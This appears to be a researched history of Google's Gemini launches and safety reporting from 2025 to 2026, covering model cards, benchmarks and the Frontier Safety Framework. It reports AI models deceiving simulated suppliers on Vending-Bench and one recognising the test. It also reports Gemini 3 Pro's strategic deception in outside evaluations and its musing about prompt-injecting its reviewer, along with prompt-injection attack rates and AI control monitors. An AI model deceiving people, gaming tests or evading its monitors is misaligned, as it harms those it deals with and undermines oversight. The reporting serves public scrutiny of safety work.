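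On 3 April, TechCrunch reported that neither 2.5 Pro nor 2.0 Flash had a model card. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that Google had already run safety tests. She described an experimental release as a limited one for collecting feedback, and said the model card would follow when the model was ready for production. That policy would be reasonable for a small preview, but it doesn't fit a model that anyone could use for free.

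The model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was short, at six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. Google described the model's design and training in general terms, included the benchmark table, and compared the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro on five automated tests of safety and helpfulness. Violations of Google's content rules in text, for example, fell by 3.6 percentage points, but Google did not give the rates themselves, so readers can't tell whether violations had been common or rare. Google named "over-refusals and tone" as the main safety limitations, since the model could still sound "preachy" when refusing a request.

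The model card listed tests that Google had carried out under the Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results from them, so it had no findings on whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. It did not mention any outside testers. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon", and on 28 April it added 17 pages of results, which mentioned outside testers without naming them. The full technical report followed in June.

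The dispute resumed on 29 August with an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), signed by a cross-party group of 60 British lawmakers. The signatories, now 63, include members of both houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, commit to a timetable for safety reports, and say who tests each model and when.

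### What Google had promised

Google had made its first relevant pledge at the White House in July 2023, when it agreed to publish reports on major new models that went beyond the existing state of the art. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, recounted that these reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted" and the results of adversarial testing, and should cover dangerous capabilities as far as was responsible.

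The second was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, dates the summit to February, as does TIME, but the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) first appeared on 21 May.) Three passages matter here, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full:

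- Companies will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and suitable and unsuitable uses.
- Under paragraph I, they will assess risks at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system", and should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- Under paragraph VIII, they will explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks.

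Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw the short model card as evidence of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by mid-April, or that it might have had the results and been withholding them until a fuller launch. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

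Neither the White House wording nor the Seoul promise to report capabilities has a deadline, so the complaint about lateness is weak if the pledges are read literally. A report that came three weeks or three months after the model could still satisfy them. But most people would expect a promised report on a model's risks to come out at about the same time as the model, and Google could have specified a delay of several weeks when it signed if it wanted one.

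There isn't good evidence that Google skipped its own tests before release. Google said it had done them, and Bankston was guessing from the absence of results. Google was less forthcoming about outside testing. In April, it did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model. In August, it told TIME that it had shared 2.5 Pro with UK AISI, the British institute, and with companies including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also admitted that UK AISI had received the model only after the public release.

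This admission does not prove a breach of paragraph I, which leaves outside evaluation to the company's judgement and uses "home governments" to mean those of the countries where companies have their headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Still, an institute that gets a model after its public release can't warn anyone beforehand. Google's statement to TIME described checks by UK AISI as "part of our development process", which would lead most readers to think the checks took place before release.

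The critics' case is strongest on Paragraph VIII. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls Google's silence about government testing an explicit violation. It overstates one detail by claiming that none of Google's later reports said whether governments were involved. The *Gemini 2.5* technical report did say that Google brings in "a government body" to test models with new or much stronger abilities, but did not name the body or say when it had tested 2.5 Pro. Google had promised to explain how governments take part, so it should have been able to answer a journalist who asked, but it took almost five months to do so.

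OpenAI's safety report on its Deep Research tool was also late, by 22 days, and by the end of August xAI had not published one for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because Google DeepMind is based in London.

### What Google published next

Google DeepMind's prompt-injection study, published in May, dealt mostly with the Flash models. In June, Google added results for Pro in the *Gemini 2.5* technical report. Random-token attacks, which had almost stopped working against 2.5 Flash in the email test, succeeded against 2.5 Pro in 63.8% of cases. TAP attacks succeeded less often against Pro than against Flash, in 30.8% of cases, but Google concluded that Pro, the more capable model, was less resilient overall.

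The June report also included the dangerous-capability results that the first model card lacked. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra protection, and lower alert thresholds that give it time to prepare. Google found that 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical level but had crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. The model solved six of twelve hacking challenges meant for experienced professionals, with up to 50 tries at each. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

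External testers had several weeks with a version from 6 May but did not test the final version. They could turn off the safety filters. Google paid them for their time and summarised their findings but did not name the testers.

The next model card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), was much better. Dated 1 August, it runs to 20 pages and covers a version of 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google reported that this model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. A model at that level could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker, making a mass-casualty event substantially more achievable.

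Eight internal and seven external experts provided part of the evidence by working through attack scenarios with the model. They judged that it gave substantially more help than web searches with some stages, though other tests still found errors and gaps. Google decided to act as if the risk were real. It added measures to block dangerous answers, monitored for misuse, and had its internal safety council review the case for release before launch. Some external testing was still under way when the model card came out, and Google again did not name the testers.

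Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025. The February version, which it applied to the 2.5 models, covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and "deceptive alignment", the risk that a model might evade human oversight. In September, it added a critical level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. It also gave more attention to models that might resist correction or shutdown, and extended its safety reviews to large-scale use of advanced AI-research models inside Google before any public launch.

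## Gemini 3 and the launches that followed, November 2025 to late 2026

Google announced Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. In the launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Pichai described what each generation had added. Gemini 1 brought multimodality (handling images, sound and video as well as text) and the long context window. Gemini 2 laid the foundation for agents and improved reasoning, and Gemini 3 combined all of this "so you can bring any idea to life". His account simplifies the earlier launches, since most of the agents Google showed in December 2024 were prototypes that few people could use.

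Pichai began by reporting that the Gemini app had passed 650 million monthly users and that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, had 2 billion. The app's number is the better measure of demand, because people see AI Overviews without choosing to.

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, who wrote the main part of the post, called the release "another big step on the path toward AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They did not define the term or say how much further there was to go. The post also refers to a Gemini era, a Gemini 3 era, an agentic era, a new era of intelligence and a next era of Gemini.

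### The scores, and the rivals left out of the text

Google released one model that day, Gemini 3 Pro, in preview. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that it topped LMArena with a score of 1501 and "significantly outperforms 2.5 Pro on every major AI benchmark". They did not name OpenAI or Anthropic in the text. The comparison with rivals was in a table, which readers could see in the model card before Google meant them to. Kellogg (2025), in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, copied out the scores after Google took the file down. These are some of them, in per cent:

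| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5 | 21.6 | 13.7 | 26.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 31.1 | 4.9 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.9 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2025 (maths), no tools | 95.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| MathArena Apex (very hard maths) | 23.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Some of these leads are very large. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver has to work out the rule behind a few example grids and apply it to a new one, so memorised facts help little. Gemini 3 scored 45.1% in Deep Think mode when it could run code.

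Google was third on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix real software bugs. A reader of the launch post would not have known this, because Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that Gemini 3 Pro's 76.2% was far ahead of 2.5 Pro and compared it with no other model. Anthropic had announced 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and OpenAI had announced 76.3% for GPT-5.1 earlier in November. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so Google was about five tasks behind Anthropic, which is practically a tie and much closer than the 6.5-point gap in March.

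Independent testers mostly confirmed the lead. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *Gemini 3 Pro* page ranks the model first of 147 at its release, with 153 points to 151 for the best OpenAI model in the comparison. The review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis also found it well ahead overall, though GPT-5.1 did better on following instructions, reasoning over long texts and AIME (99% to 96%).

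One result in the same review is hard to reconcile with the post's claim that Gemini 3 Pro solves problems "with a high degree of reliability". AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and scores a model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of correct ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored +13, easily the best result so far, with 53% correct, so it must have answered about 40% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer only about 7%. It gave more correct answers than its rivals, but when it didn't have the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining.

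### A year of running a vending machine

The post cited Vending-Bench 2 as evidence of long-range planning. The benchmark is from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. A model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

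Gemini 3 Pro finished with $5,478, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 or GPT-5.1. According to Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning*, a run can take 6,000 messages, so staying on task is hard. But Andon Labs credited the win largely to haggling. Gemini could estimate roughly what a wholesale price should be, and it kept negotiating or looking for another supplier until it got one, whereas GPT-5.1 seems to have trusted its suppliers too much. Haggling is a useful commercial skill, but it isn't quite the planning ability for which Google cited the result. Andon Labs also estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, so Gemini still had a lot of room to improve.

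Newer models have earned much more. The 2026 scores below are from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026.

| Model | Average final balance | Compared with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 2.8 times as much |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 2.6 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 2.0 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 1.9 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 1.7 times |
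| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | $5,478 | – |

No Gemini model was in the top six on the leaderboard at Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page that month.

Andon Labs found that all three models it tested for the September article deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Ranking models by bank balance does not penalise this behaviour, so a model can rank higher by deceiving suppliers.

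The benchmark may also be becoming less informative. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, ranked only twelfth. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing the benchmark. It treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as traps, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. When a model suspects it is being tested, a low score is hard to interpret as a lack of planning ability.

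### Antigravity and Gemini Agent

Google released two agents with Gemini 3. One was Antigravity, a program for writing software in which agents can directly use the code editor, the terminal (where a user types commands to the computer) and a web browser. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that these agents could plan and carry out several whole tasks at once and check their own code. In their example, an agent plans a flight-tracking app, writes it, then opens it in a browser to see whether it works.

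Gemini Agent was for everyday tasks, such as booking local services or organizing a Gmail inbox. It was close to what Pichai had described in December 2024. At first, only subscribers to Google AI Ultra, the most expensive plan, could use it.

The post describes Gemini Agent as working "under your control and guidance", which leaves unclear what the agent can do without asking. Google's announcement for the Gemini app is more specific, saying that the agent asks for confirmation before critical steps such as buying something or sending a message. Antigravity gives developers more choice, letting them approve terminal commands one by one or have the agent run them without asking.

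Any email in an inbox could contain a prompt injection, so it matters where Google puts the confirmation step. A confirmation before sending would stop an agent from forwarding private emails to an attacker, if the user read the request before approving it. It would do less against an injected instruction to archive a message from the bank, because archiving sends nothing.

### "Our most secure model yet"

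The safety section has two paragraphs and just under 100 words, fewer than Google wrote on the subject for Gemini 1.5. In the first, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu called Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and said it had undergone Google's most comprehensive safety evaluations so far. They claimed it was less sycophantic (less prone to telling users what they want to hear), more resistant to prompt injection and better protected against misuse for cyberattacks. In the second, they wrote that UK AISI had received early access and that Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode had independently assessed the model. Google also held Deep Think back for some weeks for more safety testing.

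Google named outside testers on launch day, which was progress after the long wait for those names with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also published the model card and a Frontier Safety Framework report on time, in November 2025. The improvement over the previous release was noted in a discussion on thezvi, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

The documents give much less support to the specific claims. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has no figures for sycophancy or prompt injection. It reports automated tests of harmful content, in which Gemini 3 Pro improved on 2.5 Pro by 10.4% for text but did slightly worse for images (3.1%) and across languages (0.2%). Google's staff checked the losses by hand and found them overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. As in the 2.5 Pro model card, Google gave only the changes, not the underlying rates. It listed jailbreaks (prompts that get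 a model to ignore its safety rules) as one of the main remaining risks.

Outside evidence on sycophancy is limited but tends to support Google's claim. The discussion on thezvi cites Spiral-Bench, which uses a language model to judge how much another model flatters users or reinforces their delusions. Gemini 3 Pro's result was middling, perhaps a bit better than 2.5 Pro's. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes the makers of another new leaderboard, who called the model the largest leap in a long time but found it did less well on their safety evaluation.

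### What the Frontier Safety Framework report found

Google DeepMind's 25-page *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the framework's critical capability levels.

| Risk area | Main finding | Early alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate answers, but rarely new or detailed enough to help an attacker much | Not reached |
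| Cyberattacks | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 newer, more realistic ones from start to finish | Reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Changed people's views more than written arguments did, but no more than 2.5 Pro | Not reached |
| AI research | Better than 2.5 Pro on some tasks, still far from automating a research team | Not reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Solved 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth | None set |

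The cyber result complicates the claim of better protection against misuse. The 2.5 models had solved six of the same 12 challenges, so the new model was considerably better at hacking, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because it had some extra tools, such as web search. Google wrote that its safeguards substantially reduced the risk but didn't report how often they stopped harmful requests.

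In the weapons evaluations, Google's later analysis confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed only the alert threshold, not the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross even the alert threshold, but Google had revised its framework in between to focus on expected real-world harm instead of capability alone. Google had good reason to do so, since a model can have extensive knowledge of chemistry without making an attack more likely. But the change in status does not mean that Gemini 3 Pro had less knowledge than Deep Think, and it did notably better on one test of planning laboratory cloning.

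To test for manipulation, Google ran a study with 610 people. Some talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. Google then measured whether people changed their opinions and whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition. In separate tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than 2.5 Pro, even when nobody had asked it to persuade anyone, but this did not make it more effective.

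The most worrying result came from outside testers, who found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". They had put the model in situations where it could gain an advantage by deceiving a user or developer about its actions. Google's experts agreed that such situations could occasionally arise when people used the model as an agent. They considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. That reasoning is sound for Gemini 3 Pro, but it might not hold for later models, which could be better at both. Google left the finding out of both the launch post and the model card, and did not name the testers.

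In the transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial environment. In one stealth test, it wrote that the reviewer might be a language model that it could "prompt-inject". Given a contradictory task during training, it wrote, "My trust in reality is fading". Google looked for cases in which the model had deliberately underperformed and found none. This check was possible because the model writes out its reasoning in readable language. By Google's measures, 99.98% of the samples appeared comprehensible. A model that learned to reason less legibly would be much harder to check this way.

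### Code red

Google's lead alarmed OpenAI. On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, according to reports in The Information and the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI would delay other work, including advertising and agents for shopping and health. The New York Times had reported a "code red" at Google three years earlier, after ChatGPT came out.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and reported scores of 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, the latter above the 45.1% that Google had called unprecedented three weeks before. OpenAI's executives said the model had been in development for months, so the memo can't have been the main reason OpenAI built it. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.5, six days after Gemini 3, and it scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

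Epoch AI's current ranking puts Gemini 3 Pro 55th of 240 models.

### 2026: the missing 3.5 Pro and Gemini 4

Google followed up with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but published less about its safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its safety policies and evaluation methods. thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticised Google for summarising the dangerous-capability tests without giving details.

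Google then released no new top-end model for a time. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) recounts that the company kept releasing smaller, cheaper Flash models while OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead. In May, Pichai promised the next major model for June. Most observers expected it to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, which never came out. Axios reported in July that poor morale at Google DeepMind was part of the reason for the delay.

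On 30 September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. At first, only a small group of trusted cybersecurity defenders could use it, while Google took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process. Mills relayed a Bloomberg report that some employees had found the model lacking, which Google called inaccurate. Google released the model generally on 13 October.

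The launch now included a separate post on safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), published the same day. It accompanied Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long. Besides misuse, the report covers loss of control, cheating and overreach by the model, and "AI control", meaning safeguards such as monitoring that should work even if a model has bad aims. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes how Google had already been building such monitors into the agents its own staff use. Google found that some components of AI research were becoming automated, but that the whole process had not accelerated significantly.

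The phrase "agentic era" no longer appears in the headlines. The September post's title includes the phrase "our next era of frontier intelligence", and the October post is titled "Built to solve your hardest problems". Agents are still a common subject, however. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page describes the models as a way to "Build intelligent agents", and Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, treats "agentic workflows" as an ordinary feature.

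Google also kept its habit of leaving competitors' names out of the text of its posts. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an automated audit, found them only in the charts, where Argon led outright on 13 of 19 rows. But IT之家's *谷歌更新Android Bench* (2026) reported in late October that Argon came only fifth on Google's own test of Android programming, with 21.3% against 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, although the Claude model cost almost six times as much to run.

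A newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, has brought Google closer to the leading models. On 19 November it was second on Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, a test of financial analysts' work, scoring 68.56% to Claude Fable 5.2's 69.47%. A week later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 specialist fields and called Neon "an impressive improvement from Google but still overrated".
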